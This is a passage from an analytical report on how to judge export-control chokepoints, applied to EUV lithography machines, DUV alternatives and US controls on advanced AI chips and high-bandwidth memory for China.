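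The same chapter and O'Hanlon and colleagues both require the good to matter. Americans import nearly all their coffee and bananas, but cutting off the supply would not win anyone major concessions. O'Hanlon and colleagues exclude most aluminium production on similar grounds, since much of the metal goes into drink cans and the United States could build recycling plants fairly fast. How much a good matters depends on what the target uses it for, so this condition is part of choosing the aim and target.

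### Why adding up scores misleads

When a coalition cuts off a target, the target can buy from sellers outside the coalition, switch to a substitute, make the input itself, or deceive the coalition's suppliers. Concentration, substitutability, replication lead time and observability determine, in that order, how well these options work.

For a state that needs large quantities, supplies from different sources add up, so a control fails if any one source is large enough. If outside sellers cover 10 per cent of the state's need, substitutes 15 per cent and smuggling another 15, it is 60 per cent short until its own factories open. If smuggling rises to 75 per cent, the state's whole need is met, and it no longer matters how few outside sellers there are or how long the factories take to open.

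Adding up scores conceals this. The three inputs below are invented, with each criterion marked from 1 (weak for the coalition) to 5 (strong).

| | Concentration | Difficulty of substitution | Lead time | Observability | Sum | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monopoly that others can copy in a month | 5 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 16 | 1 |
| Slow-to-copy good whose diversion nobody can see | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 16 | 1 |
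| Input with no outstanding strength | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 15 | 3 |

The first two goods have the highest total scores. But a buyer who keeps two months' stock of the monopolist's product will never run short, because a new source opens after one month. The second good may take ten years to copy, but if front companies can buy 90 per cent of what the target needs, the target is only 10 per cent short during that time. The third good has the lowest total score, but it is the only one whose loss would cause the target lasting trouble.

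Multiplying the scores ranks these three correctly, at 125, 125 and 192. But it still ranks the one-month monopoly above an input that scores 3 on every criterion, which gets 81 and could cause a real shortage. The lowest score is a better guide than the sum or the product.

Adding up published ratings raises the same problem. Sastry and colleagues rate trained AI models and skilled people on detectability, quantifiability, excludability and concentration. For concentration, they rate models high and people medium. If low counts as 1, medium as 2 and high as 3, both total 7. Yet a government that wants to control them faces quite different problems, because anyone who has a model's file can copy it, while an engineer can't be copied. Sastry and colleagues sensibly do not add up their ratings.

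Bromley and colleagues rate gallium high on the first two layers, low on the third and medium on adaptive capacity, and call it medium overall without adding the ratings up. A high mark for adaptive capacity is good for the buyer, while a high mark on the other layers is bad, so a simple total would count copper's many substitutes and large inventories as a danger. They give the most weight to what happened in any earlier attempt to withhold the good, so the continued production of gallium electronics counts for more than China's 95 to 98 per cent share of the raw metal. But past adaptation may depend on channels that are closing, and they therefore expect gallium's rating to rise.

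### Which weaknesses a coalition can make up for

Low concentration can be overcome by persuading more governments to join the controls. Firms in several member countries make many of the goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's control list, and the members still restrict their export. High concentration is therefore not strictly necessary, but it reduces the number of governments that have to agree. Beyond a handful of governments, an agreement becomes hard to reach and keep.

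If a coalition cannot tell the target's orders from anyone else's, it can take the cruder step of refusing all customers outside its own territory. Concentration also helps when observability is poor, because with a single supplier the coalition has only one set of records to check, and the supplier can limit how much it makes. Sastry and colleagues say that a concentrated supply chain makes computing power easier to detect, measure and withhold.

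In *Economic Warfare and Military Power*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Benjamin Jensen and Jacob Clayton put more weight on observability. They base economic warfare on three principles, two of which correspond roughly to substitutability and the speed of adjustment, and argue that none of them works without verification. A coalition may pick an input that has no substitute and still fail if traders can relabel it or send it through a third country. After 2022, Russia obtained chips through intermediaries in Central Asia, in transactions too small and fast for audits to catch. Jensen and Clayton add that a coalition has to detect diversion before the target turns the goods into weapons. That need applies to any control that lets some customers buy and not others, but not to a complete ban, at least while the suppliers themselves obey.

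An easy substitute is harder to counter, because extending the control to it means assessing a wider market, which usually has more sellers. The coalition can counter a short lead time only if the new factory needs something else the coalition controls. If the factory needs only common machines and ordinary skills, as in mask-making, the coalition has no remedy, even if its monopoly is complete today.

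### Cohesion

A long lead time helps a large coalition less than a single government, because the coalition has to hold together for as long as the control is meant to work. In the lead-time example of the machine, the target needed six years after the cut-off to finish its own version. Suppose the control needs every member government, and each has a 5 per cent chance of dropping out in any year, independently of the others. The probability that the control lasts six years is then 74 per cent with one government (0.95⁶), 40 per cent with three (0.95¹⁸) and 16 per cent with six. For the chemical that the target can replace in a year, three governments would have an 86 per cent chance of holding together long enough.

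Governments do not act independently. When one leaves the coalition, its firms take the business the others have given up, which makes the others more likely to leave too. A coalition may therefore last longer than this calculation implies and then collapse quickly. A member that supplies only a small share can also leave without doing much damage.

Bromley and colleagues suggest asking whether a partner sees the same threat, how much its consumers and industry will put up with, and whether its support would survive a change of government. They ask this about allies that are reducing their own dependence, but a coalition that imposes a control needs the same answers. Formal rules also matter. The Wassenaar Arrangement, whose members agree on common lists of weapons and dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses), decides by consensus, so one member can block an addition.

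How a government uses its power affects its partners' loyalty. According to CSIS, American chip controls disrupted the supply chains of allied carmakers, and sanctions on companies in third countries strained the coalition instead of tightening it. In 2026 President Trump threatened European allies with tariffs over Greenland, and he threatened to end all trade with Spain over the use of its military bases. Fishman wants Congress to limit the president's power to sanction treaty allies.

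Acting together also stops customers from moving to another member of the coalition. In the three years after the G7 countries froze the reserves of Russia's central bank in 2022, the dollar's share of international payments rose, while the shares of the euro, pound and yen fell. Fishman explains that these three currencies looked just as exposed to sanctions, so switching from the dollar to them offered no protection.

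### The cost to the coalition

Fishman's best illustration of self-harm is the American tariffs on Canada. Canada sends more than 75 per cent of its exports to the United States and cannot redirect them quickly, partly because its oil and gas pipelines are already in place. Trump concluded that he had almost unlimited leverage. But American refineries and power grids use Canadian energy, and American and Canadian carmakers depend on each other. The economist David Henderson estimated that a 25 per cent tariff would cost about $700 per American household. Trump exempted the vast majority of Canadian goods from that tariff, and by December 2025 the effective rate was 3.1 per cent, the lowest for any major trading partner. The existing trade agreement between the two countries probably also contributed.

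China's rare-earth exports are the opposite case, since China can stop them at a cost of a few billion dollars and do many times that much damage abroad. Withholding gallium would cost China even less, because gallium is a by-product of aluminium refining. Copper would be expensive to withhold because China refines about half the world's copper but has to import the ore concentrate. Bromley and colleagues therefore consider the threat unlikely and call such threats "self-deterring".

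A country that uses a chokepoint risks retaliation, which can come in an unrelated market. When Washington tightened its export controls in autumn 2025, Beijing responded with sweeping rare-earth rules. Washington then withdrew the new controls and began to ease its restrictions on Nvidia's advanced AI chips, although nothing about the chips had changed.

Whether a government can withstand the economic harm also depends on its politics. In March 2026, the United States was fighting Iran, which was blocking the Strait of Hormuz, and oil prices were rising. The United States relaxed sanctions on Russian oil and lifted them on about 140 million barrels of Iranian oil. Fishman considers this low tolerance for pain the main American weakness.

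A government can reduce the harm to itself by choosing whom it cuts off. Analysts had expected Iran to leave the strait open because its own oil goes through it, but Iran could let the tankers carrying that oil pass. Good observability therefore makes a control tighter and also less harmful to the governments imposing it. A coalition that can identify the target's orders can keep its other customers instead of refusing everyone.

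### Slowing a state or stopping a small group

The same input can be a strong chokepoint against a state and a weak one against a small group. Suppose a single company makes input A, which would take a state ten years to copy, and one in five illicit orders gets through. Suppose also that fifty companies in rival countries make input B, which a state could copy in a year, but they all check their customers and catch 99 per cent of illicit orders.

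Input A is a much better choice against a state, which would have to manage for ten years on a fifth of what it needs. Input B would delay the state by a year at most, and some of the suppliers may be on its own territory. Input B is the better choice against a group that needs one delivery and tries five times. The group has a 67 per cent chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of getting input A and a 5 per cent chance (1 − 0.99⁵) of getting input B. The chance of getting input B is lower still if suppliers report the first attempt to the police.

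A government that wants to slow a state should look first at the coalition's combined share and at lead time, and can accept some leakage. To stop a small group, it should look first at observability and at how many suppliers check their orders. IFP allows for some suppliers that do not check, provided buyers cannot tell which ones.

Substitutability also depends on the target. A state that wants to build a particular industry may have only one or two routes to it, while people who want to cause a pandemic may not mind which virus they use. IFP gives the example of mice altered to catch human coronaviruses. If governments restricted the mice, an attacker could choose a different kind of virus. Restricting the usual broth for growing bacteria would be no more effective, because people already make it at home, using bodybuilding supplements for the protein. Synthetic DNA is a stronger chokepoint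 because nearly all the routes need it.

When a government threatens to cut off supply to win a concession, its own losses matter most, because the threat has to be believable and the shortage needs to last only until the target gives way.

### The assessment procedure

Evans (2009) points out in *Technological Ambiguity & the Wassenaar Arrangement* that cooperation on export controls assumes governments can identify whom the controls target, define the controlled items and control their transfer. Each of these assumptions can fail, so an assessment should begin with the first two.

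1. Name the aim, the target and the item. Decide how much the target must go without, and for how long. The description of the item has to be precise enough for a customs officer to apply. The encyclopaedia article *Wassenaar Arrangement* gives a "clear and objective specification" as one of that group's criteria for its lists.
2. Concentration. Find the smallest group of governments that controls enough of the supply, and ask whether it would hold together for the time required.
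3. Substitutability. List what else would serve the target's purpose today, including other routes to the same goal, and estimate how much of its need these would cover.
4. Replication lead time. Estimate when the target could have an adequate source of its own, allowing for its stocks and the work it has already done, and ask whether the coalition could delay it.
5. Observability. Ask whether suppliers can recognise the target's orders and whether anyone can follow the item after the sale. If not, work out what it would cost the coalition to refuse everybody.

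An assessor who finds a major way around the control, and no affordable way to close it, can stop there. Otherwise, the assessment should state which coalition could restrict which target, to what quantity and for how long. For example, it might conclude that three governments could limit a state to a fifth of the machines it wants for about six years.

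## EUV lithography machines

Controls on EUV lithography machines aim to slow China's chip industry, so their target is a state with money, engineers and time. Officials can describe the machines precisely by the wavelength of their light, 13.5 nanometres. ASML has never sold one to a customer in China.

### How an EUV machine works

A lithography machine projects the pattern for one layer of a chip from a mask onto a silicon wafer coated with photoresist. The light changes the resist, and later steps etch the pattern into the wafer. Chipmakers repeat this for dozens of layers. Light with a shorter wavelength prints finer lines. The most advanced machines of the previous generation, deep-ultraviolet (DUV) lithography, use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres. Standard EUV machines can print features of 13 nanometres, and ASML says DUV machines cannot print features that small.

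No ordinary lamp or laser emits enough light at 13.5 nanometres, so the machine makes this light from tin. According to ASML, a generator shoots droplets of molten tin through the machine at 70 metres a second. A weak laser pulse flattens each droplet, and a much stronger pulse turns it into plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms lose electrons. The plasma emits many kinds of radiation, including EUV light. This happens 50,000 times a second, and each time the laser has to hit a moving target about a fiftieth of a millimetre wide. ASML's supplier Trumpf makes the laser system, which has a power of 30 kilowatts according to the trade-fair website World of Photonics.

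Nearly everything absorbs EUV light, even air, according to TRUMPF's *What EUV lithography is*. The machine therefore has to keep the light in a vacuum and guide it with mirrors instead of glass lenses. Even the best mirrors reflect only about 70 per cent of the light, so less than 3 per cent is left after ten reflections (0.7¹⁰). The source has to be very bright to make up for this loss, and the Tribune's *Experts see political signaling behind China's EUV claims* puts the requirement for commercial machines at roughly 500 watts of EUV light. A weaker source can still print a pattern, but each wafer takes too long for the factory to make money.

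The mirrors also have to be so smooth that if one were as large as the Earth, its biggest bump would be the size of a toy car, according to heise online's *China is said to have a functioning EUV lithography system*. They take months to make, and tin from the plasma dirties the mirror that collects the light.

The wafer stage moves the wafer under the beam and must align each layer with the ones below. ASML says the stage in its NXT series of DUV machines accelerates at up to 5 g while sensors check the wafer's position about 20,000 times a second, to within about 60 picometres. That is less than the size of a silicon atom. An EUV stage needs similar precision in a vacuum.

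Many laboratories could build a crude version of one of these parts, but a chipmaker needs all of them to work together for thousands of wafers, in a machine that weighs 180 tonnes and costs around $250 million.

### One seller and the governments behind it

Caixin Global (2026) reports that ASML delivered 48 EUV machines in 2025, the world's entire supply. ASML's monopoly depends on other monopolies. All of ASML's optical modules come from a single supplier, Carl Zeiss SMT, according to a longform.social commentary on ASML's annual report. ASML spent more than twenty years developing the light source with Trumpf and the American company Cymer, which ASML bought in 2013.

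The Dutch government can refuse an export licence for an EUV machine on its own, but the pressure to do so came from Washington. Amuse on X's *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, a partisan newsletter article, recounts that during Donald Trump's first term a Chinese customer was due to receive an EUV machine that contained too little American technology for Washington to block the sale. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo raised the matter with Prime Minister Mark Rutte, the Dutch saw an American intelligence assessment, and the licence lapsed.

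Preventing China from copying an EUV machine requires more countries to cooperate than blocking the sale of one. Germany has authority over Zeiss and Trumpf, and a Chinese machine would have to use or imitate their parts. Japan matters because Nikon and Canon also make lithography equipment, although neither sells an EUV machine.

### Making do with DUV machines

Chinese chipmakers can still print fine patterns with DUV machines through multiple patterning, which splits one layer into several simpler patterns and exposes them one after another. According to lithography expert Chris Mack, co-founder of the semiconductor firm Fractilia, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *China can make advanced chips without EUV, but the bill keeps growing*, the industry's rule of thumb was that three DUV exposures cost about as much as one EUV exposure, and four cost more.

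The larger penalty is in yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. Every exposure can introduce a defect or land slightly out of line with the others. If each exposure has a 99 per cent chance of leaving a given chip intact and the chip has 20 fine layers, 82 per cent of chips survive with one EUV exposure per layer (0.99²⁰). With four DUV exposures per layer, 45 per cent survive (0.99⁸⁰). These numbers are invented and real yields depend on much else, but the results are close to industry estimates. *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*, in Hindustan Times, cites industry insiders who put the yield at about 40 per cent, compared with the usual 80.

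At half the yield, each working chip uses twice as much wafer. Designers can leave more space around each feature to make errors less harmful, but this makes the chip larger. If the chip grows by a fifth at that yield, each working chip uses 2.4 times as much wafer. Each wafer also costs more because it spends longer in the machines.

SMIC has made more advanced chips without EUV than many people expected. In 2023, engineers who took apart Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone found a processor that SMIC had made without EUV in a 7-nanometre-class process. SMIC's later N+3 process, used for Huawei's Kirin 9030, comes closer to 5 nanometres but still packs circuits less densely than TSMC's and Samsung's 5-nanometre processes. Names such as "5 nanometres" are marketing labels and do not match any measurement on the chip. SMIC also makes AI processors such as Huawei's Ascend 950 on its DUV machines.

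Memory chips are easier to make without EUV because their structures repeat. The American company Micron made competitive memory with DUV alone for several generations. It has since adopted EUV, which helped it fit over 30 per cent more bits on each wafer than its previous process did. The Chinese memory maker CXMT also wants to make competitive memory with DUV alone. The investment bank Morgan Stanley estimates that CXMT gets only about a third as many bits from a wafer as its Western competitors, and attributes about a third of that shortfall to its older process. The bank still expects CXMT's share of world supply to grow from 14 per cent in 2026 to 16 per cent in 2028, because the company is building more factories.

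How far China can get with DUV machines is uncertain. Mack doubts that 3- or 2-nanometre chips can be economically viable without EUV, and David Dai of the broker Bernstein thinks Chinese chipmakers cannot shrink their circuits any further with the tools they have. But economic viability may matter little to a government willing to pay. Morgan Stanley expects China to make 70 per cent of the AI chips it needs by 2030, up from 42 per cent in 2025. DUV machines are therefore a costly substitute that lets China make useful chips in quantity, but not the most advanced generations.

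### How long a copy takes

ASML had a working EUV prototype in 2001, and research partners such as the Belgian institute Imec began installing machines in 2006. ASML nearly ran out of money before Samsung and TSMC brought EUV into commercial production in 2018 and 2019.

In December 2025, Reuters reported in *How China built its ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival the West* (Potkin) that a team in Shenzhen had finished a prototype EUV machine in early 2025, according to two people with knowledge of the project. The prototype nearly fills a factory floor because the team made it many times larger than ASML's machines to get more power. It produces EUV light but has not made a working chip. The Chinese government wants working chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic.

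Even a first working chip in 2030 would be much faster than ASML's eighteen years, although ASML's eighteen years ended with chips for sale, which is a later milestone. The Chinese engineers already know that EUV lithography works and roughly how, which ASML had to find out. Their team also includes retired Chinese-born ASML engineers, who helped build the original machine and now work under false names. Potkin's sources said that copying the machine would have been nearly impossible without them. Around 100 recent graduates take apart and reassemble components from lithography machines while cameras film their desks, and those who succeed receive a bonus.

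The optics are the main obstacle. The team has struggled to obtain mirrors like those Zeiss makes, and the replacements that a research institute in Changchun is developing still need a lot of refinement.

Some specialists think the report made too much of the prototype. In *China's EUV "breakthrough"?*, van Gerven (2025) argued that hundreds of laboratories could produce EUV light if they tried, and that the light is useless without proper optics and masks. He also noted that the report did not mention wafer stages or measurement systems. His objection about how close the machine is to making chips is strong, because ASML spent many of its eighteen years on those parts. The programme's existence is less doubtful. According to Asia Times, a Global Times commentary criticised the Reuters report without denying that the laboratory exists. In October 2026 Richard Yu, who heads Huawei's consumer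 business, confirmed that China is developing EUV lithography, according to WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026).

Progress since then has mostly been in light sources. In autumn 2026 the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex exhibited one that it says emits more than 15 watts and can run for over 100 hours. The company did not switch it on at the exhibition, and Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* suggests that it measured the light at the plasma, whereas ASML measures what is left after the collector mirror. Langdao expects to bring the source to market in three to five years. Company staff said in World Journal's *打破壟斷？* that about 90 per cent of its components are Chinese and that the rest are mainly key parts the company has trouble importing.

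| Light source | Date | EUV power |
|---|---|---|
| Cymer, in early ASML machines | 2012 | up to 11 watts |
| Cymer | 2013 | about 40 watts |
| Harbin Institute of Technology | reported 2025 | about 100 watts |
| Langdao Silex | 2026 | over 15 watts (company's claim) |
| ASML's current machines | 2026 | about 600 watts |

The Harbin source is less advanced than its wattage suggests. It adds an electric discharge to the laser, and analysts cited by Asia Times think the physics makes this method hard to scale up, which is why companies use it mainly for inspection. Lin Nan, who once led light-source technology at ASML, and the start-up EUVIC Optics are both working with solid-state lasers, which Chinese industry already makes in large numbers, instead of the carbon dioxide lasers ASML uses. *На пути к передовому китайскому литографу* (2026) reported in late November that EUVIC had raised about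 $7 million. That cannot pay for a lithography machine, given that ASML spent €4.7 billion on research and development in 2025 alone. EUVIC's founder says the prototype could already be used to inspect chips and develop photoresist.

If Langdao's figure is comparable to Cymer's, China's publicly known light sources are about where ASML's were in 2012, seven years before TSMC's first commercial EUV chips. The same pace from 2026 would put China's first commercial EUV chips in 2033. The secret project in Shenzhen may be ahead of this schedule, and knowing the solution should save time, but Langdao's power may be lower than it looks and the mirrors may take longer to develop than the light source. Specialists interviewed by Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, doubt that China can develop a viable machine within a decade. Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University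 thinks the announcements partly serve to persuade Washington that its restrictions are pointless.

In the gap model, the target has no stockpile of whole EUV machines and can't get any past the controls, so the gap equals the remaining lead time. If the Shenzhen team makes chips with its machine in 2030, the gap will have lasted about eleven years since the Dutch stopped the sale of EUV machines to China in 2019. It will last several more years before a factory can rely on the Shenzhen machine.

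China is closer to replacing imported DUV machines. In July 2026 a person familiar with the matter told Potkin, in *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says*, that the state-owned company Shanghai Aishengna had begun mass production of immersion machines, which put a layer of water between the lens and the wafer to print finer patterns. The Information, which broke the story, reported a plan for about five machines in 2026 and roughly 20 in 2027. SMIC and CXMT are among the expected customers. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) compares the five machines with ASML's 130.

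The Chinese machines need more testing, and analysts at JP Morgan Chase pointed out that a handful of tools is little evidence that they can run reliably over thousands of wafers. Ahn recalls that China announced a similar DUV machine a few years ago, and he has not heard of a factory using it for mass production. But China does not need to match ASML's output. By one estimate, its factories now hold 340 or more DUV machines. They held fewer than half as many when 2023 ended, so they have been adding about 60 a year. If the home-grown machines work, 20 in 2027 would cover about a third of a year's additions.

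### Whole machines, parts and people

Outsiders can track EUV machines more easily than almost any other controlled good. ASML ships a few dozen a year, each about the size of a school bus, to a handful of well-known chipmakers. Its engineers help install the machines and regularly maintain them, so a stolen one would soon be of little use. heise online concludes that the restrictions apparently work well for this reason.

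Components are much harder to track. Potkin's sources said that the Shenzhen team salvages parts from older ASML machines, buys others on second-hand markets, and sometimes uses chains of intermediary companies to hide the buyer. Banks regularly auction used chipmaking equipment, and Alibaba's auction site listed older ASML machines as recently as October 2025. Two sources said the prototype also contains export-restricted parts from Nikon and Canon. Canon said it was not aware of this, and Nikon declined to comment. Some of this trade is legal, since factories sell machines they no longer need, and ASML itself sold 27 used systems in 2025.

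Knowledge is even harder to control, because employees take it with them when they leave. European privacy law limits how far ASML can track former employees, and confidentiality agreements are difficult to enforce in China. In 2019, ASML won an $845 million judgment against a former engineer it accused of stealing trade secrets. He filed for bankruptcy and still works in Beijing with government support. ASML restricts which of its own staff can see EUV information, and the Dutch government is drafting rules for screening people at research institutions.

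ASML may know exactly where its DUV machines are, but the same machine can print chips for cars or for AI, so the coalition cannot tell from a machine's location what it is being used to make. Maintenance visits give ASML some idea of how a factory uses its machines. A ban on servicing would end these visits and might also speed up copying. A lithography veteran who writes as Lithos Graphein expects that the machines would then pass to Aishengna, which could hire ASML's local staff and take the machines apart.

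### Export rules and their cost

The Netherlands has refused EUV exports to China since 2019 and extended its controls to the best DUV machines in 2023. In September 2024 it took over the licensing of two less advanced immersion models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, from the United States. US controls introduced in October 2022 also cover chipmaking equipment, including some made abroad. Japan has required licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment since July 2023.

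Washington now wants to close off most of the remaining DUV trade. The MATCH Act, introduced in April 2026, would have American officials negotiate with allies for a few months, then impose controls on the companies of any ally that had not adopted equivalent ones. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports that in early December 2026 congressional leaders agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century. The act is not yet law. Its latest version would require companies to get American permission to service restricted machines in China, which an earlier version banned.

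The Dutch government formally rejected the bill in November, and the European Commission also wants Congress to scrap it. Both consider export licensing a national decision, so their objection is not only about ASML's profits. The Netherlands may therefore become less willing to cooperate on EUV, where its consent matters most.

The timing also weakens a ban on new DUV sales. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reports that CXMT and another memory maker, YMTC, have stockpiled enough machines for three years of expansion, until about 2029. By then Aishengna may be delivering in quantity. Chinese factories cannot stockpile servicing, and without it their yields would start to fall within 12 to 18 months.

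Withholding EUV machines costs ASML little. It had a backlog of €38.8 billion at the end of 2025, so machines it is barred from selling to China go to other customers. Withholding DUV machines would cost it more. China provided 33 per cent of ASML's €32.7 billion revenue in 2025, or about €11 billion. For 2026, ASML expects China to provide about 20 per cent of €44 billion to €45 billion, or roughly €9 billion. The share has dropped mainly because sales elsewhere have grown. ASML's chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, estimated that a full ban on servicing machines in China would cut revenue by 14 to 15 per cent.

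Other industries would also suffer, because China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips, which go into cars and consumer electronics, and it could not expand that production without new DUV machines.

Dassen argues in The Vanguard USA's *ASML CFO says MATCH Act bill would backfire on China* that wider limits might slow China but would not stop it, and would push it to develop its own tools faster. ASML has an obvious interest in this conclusion. Bernstein's figures also suggest that China began replacing foreign tools without a wider ban. Local suppliers' share of the Chinese market for chipmaking equipment rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026, while ASML was still selling most of its DUV range there.

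## Advanced AI chips

China can make useful AI chips with its DUV machines, but not enough for its own developers, who also want the better chips designed in the United States. The US government has restricted sales of those chips to China since October 2022. The aim is to slow a rival state, as with the restrictions on EUV machines, but AI chips are harder to track because they are small and Nvidia sells millions of them a year.

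The United States decides which chips to control mainly by their total processing performance, which is the number of trillions of operations a chip can do per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 does about 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 16,000. Companies can respond by selling chips that stay below the limit. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of one such product, Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500, with a total list price of over $35 billion.

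### From design to data centre

Engineers at companies such as Nvidia and AMD design AI chips with specialised software. Neither company owns a chip factory. TSMC makes Nvidia's H200 in Taiwan, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. Other companies make the high-bandwidth memory (HBM). They grind memory chips thin, stack eight or more of them and connect the layers with vertical wires, because a fast processor would otherwise spend much of its time waiting for data. A packaging plant then mounts the processor and several memory stacks on a shared base with very short connections. Server makers typically put eight finished chips into one machine, and cloud companies or AI developers install the machines in data centres.

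| Step | Main suppliers outside China | Governments with authority | Chinese counterparts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, AMD | United States | Huawei, Cambricon, Iluvatar CoreX |
| Fabrication | TSMC, Samsung | Taiwan, South Korea | SMIC |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States | CXMT (trial production) |
| Packaging | TSMC | Taiwan | Domestic packaging firms |
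| Cloud computing | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | United States | Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei |

The United States, Taiwan and South Korea could together deny China nearly all foreign supply. The United States can do much of this alone, because its rules also cover chips that foreign factories make with American technology. Until recently, some Chinese companies designed their own chips and ordered them from Samsung or TSMC, relying on self-screening to decide whether the order needed an American licence. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 largely closed this route. Samsung and TSMC soon halted some shipments to Chinese customers while they waited for licences, according to a Financial Times report cited in Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*.

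### Chinese chips

Huawei's Ascend 950 series is the most prominent Chinese alternative. The table compares its specifications, as given in OhmyNews' *화웨이·딥시크가 정의하는 '차세대 데이터센터'* (2026), with those Nvidia publishes for the H200.

| Chip | 8-bit operations per second | Memory | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 1 quadrillion | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s |
| Ascend 950DT | 1 quadrillion | 144 GB | 4 TB/s |
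| Nvidia H200 | about 2 quadrillion | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s |

The 950DT has about half the H200's processing speed but nearly the same memory. Processing speed is the main limit when a model reads a long question, but memory bandwidth matters more when it writes the answer, because the chip has to read the active weights from memory for each token (a word or part of a word). DeepSeek's V4 Pro model has 49 billion active weights, which take up 49 gigabytes at 8 bits each. If a single chip could hold everything the model needs, memory bandwidth would limit one user to about 80 tokens a second on the 950DT, 33 on the 950PR and 98 on the H200. The 950DT therefore comes close to the H200 in writing answers but falls well behind in training, which needs a great deal of processing.

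The H200 is two generations behind Nvidia's best chips, and Nvidia also has an advantage in software. Its CUDA libraries have had more than fifteen years of refinement, while CANN, Huawei's equivalent, covers fewer operations well. Huawei's engineers can partly make up for this by working closely with DeepSeek and tuning only the operations its models use most.

DeepSeek has announced that it will install 160,000 units of the 950DT in Inner Mongolia. By the specifications above, they would have about the same total processing speed as 80,000 H200s.

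Developers can also get more out of each chip. Storing weights in 4 bits instead of 8 halves the data the chip has to read, but makes the model somewhat less accurate. DeepSeek's V4 compresses what it keeps of a long text, so that with a million tokens of context each new token takes about 27 per cent of the computation V4's predecessor needed. These methods let China make do with weaker memory, but they don't close the gap with American developers, who can use them on more and better chips.

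### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company can use a restricted chip without importing it by renting time on one in a foreign data centre. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers American export controls, used to treat such rentals as outside its rules because the provider ships nothing to the user (WilmerHale, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026).

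Under a November 2026 rule, a supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will give companies based in China, or in any of 21 other countries including Russia and Iran, access to more than 12 million TPP in one data centre or several linked ones. That equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule also covers chips already installed abroad if their use changes, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) says that a data centre also needs a licence to train a model itself and give such a customer the result. Operators that already serve these customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

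Revenue figures suggest that Chinese companies used foreign data centres heavily. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports a forecast by the investment bank Jefferies that the new rules could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year. Nvidia's licensed sales of H200s and related chips to China were only $2.4 billion in the quarter to 25 October. The forecast is a rough guide to Chinese use, because the rules also require licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil even if no Chinese company will use the chips, with an exception for customers headquartered in the United States. Nvidia expects no effect on its total revenue, since other buyers are waiting for the chips. At least one Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, has already lost access, cancelling a $150 million lease of Nvidia's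 Blackwell chips.

The rule has weak points. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) defines linked data centres as ones networked to share resources and balance workloads. A company might therefore rent 700 chips at each of ten separate sites and stay below the limit. It would struggle to train one large model that way, but it could answer users' questions, because each question is a separate job. A court might also decide that BIS exceeded its powers. WilmerHale notes that BIS had asked Congress for a new law on remote access, apparently because it thought it needed one.

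### Memory and the lead time

Chinese chipmakers can make processors without EUV, though with low yields. *China's AI chips hit three walls* (Li, 2026) reports that their competition is now shifting towards memory, packaging and the connections between chips. Of these, memory currently seems to limit output most. The United States tightened its controls on exports of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to China in December 2024. Almost two years later, in late November 2026, *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reported that no Chinese company could make HBM in volume.

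Chinese chipmakers buy much of their high-bandwidth memory (HBM) on the grey market, where it typically costs several times what buyers elsewhere pay, according to The Standard's *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026). Huawei raised the indicated price of its 950DT chip by 20 to 50 per cent in two months, to more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000). HBM is scarce worldwide, so export controls don't account for all of this increase. The premium Chinese buyers pay over buyers elsewhere is a better sign of the controls' effect.

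CXMT is the most likely Chinese source of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Its version of HBM3E, a recent generation, is reportedly in risk production, a trial run before the process is fully qualified. CXMT has three factories that can each process around 100,000 wafers a month. OhmyNews reports that it plans to devote 20 per cent of its capacity to HBM in 2026, which would be about 60,000 wafers a month, although CXMT's share prospectus lists no HBM project. If the plan is real, the main shortage is of skill in stacking memory chips. If each layer bonded correctly 95 per cent of the time, only 66 per cent of eight-layer stacks (0.95⁸) and 54 per cent of twelve-layer stacks (0.95¹²) would work.

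Huawei says it designs its own HBM but hasn't said who makes it, so outsiders can't tell how much of the 950 series depends on foreign memory. If CXMT reached useful volume during 2027, the gap since controls were tightened in December 2024 would be two to three years. Grey-market supplies have made that gap much less severe than a complete cut-off would have. CXMT would still be behind the South Korean makers, which have moved on to the next generation.

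Memory adds to the lead time that lithography imposes. If China solved its memory problem now, it would probably make more AI chips, but the yield of its DUV machines would then limit how many.

### Large clusters and single chips

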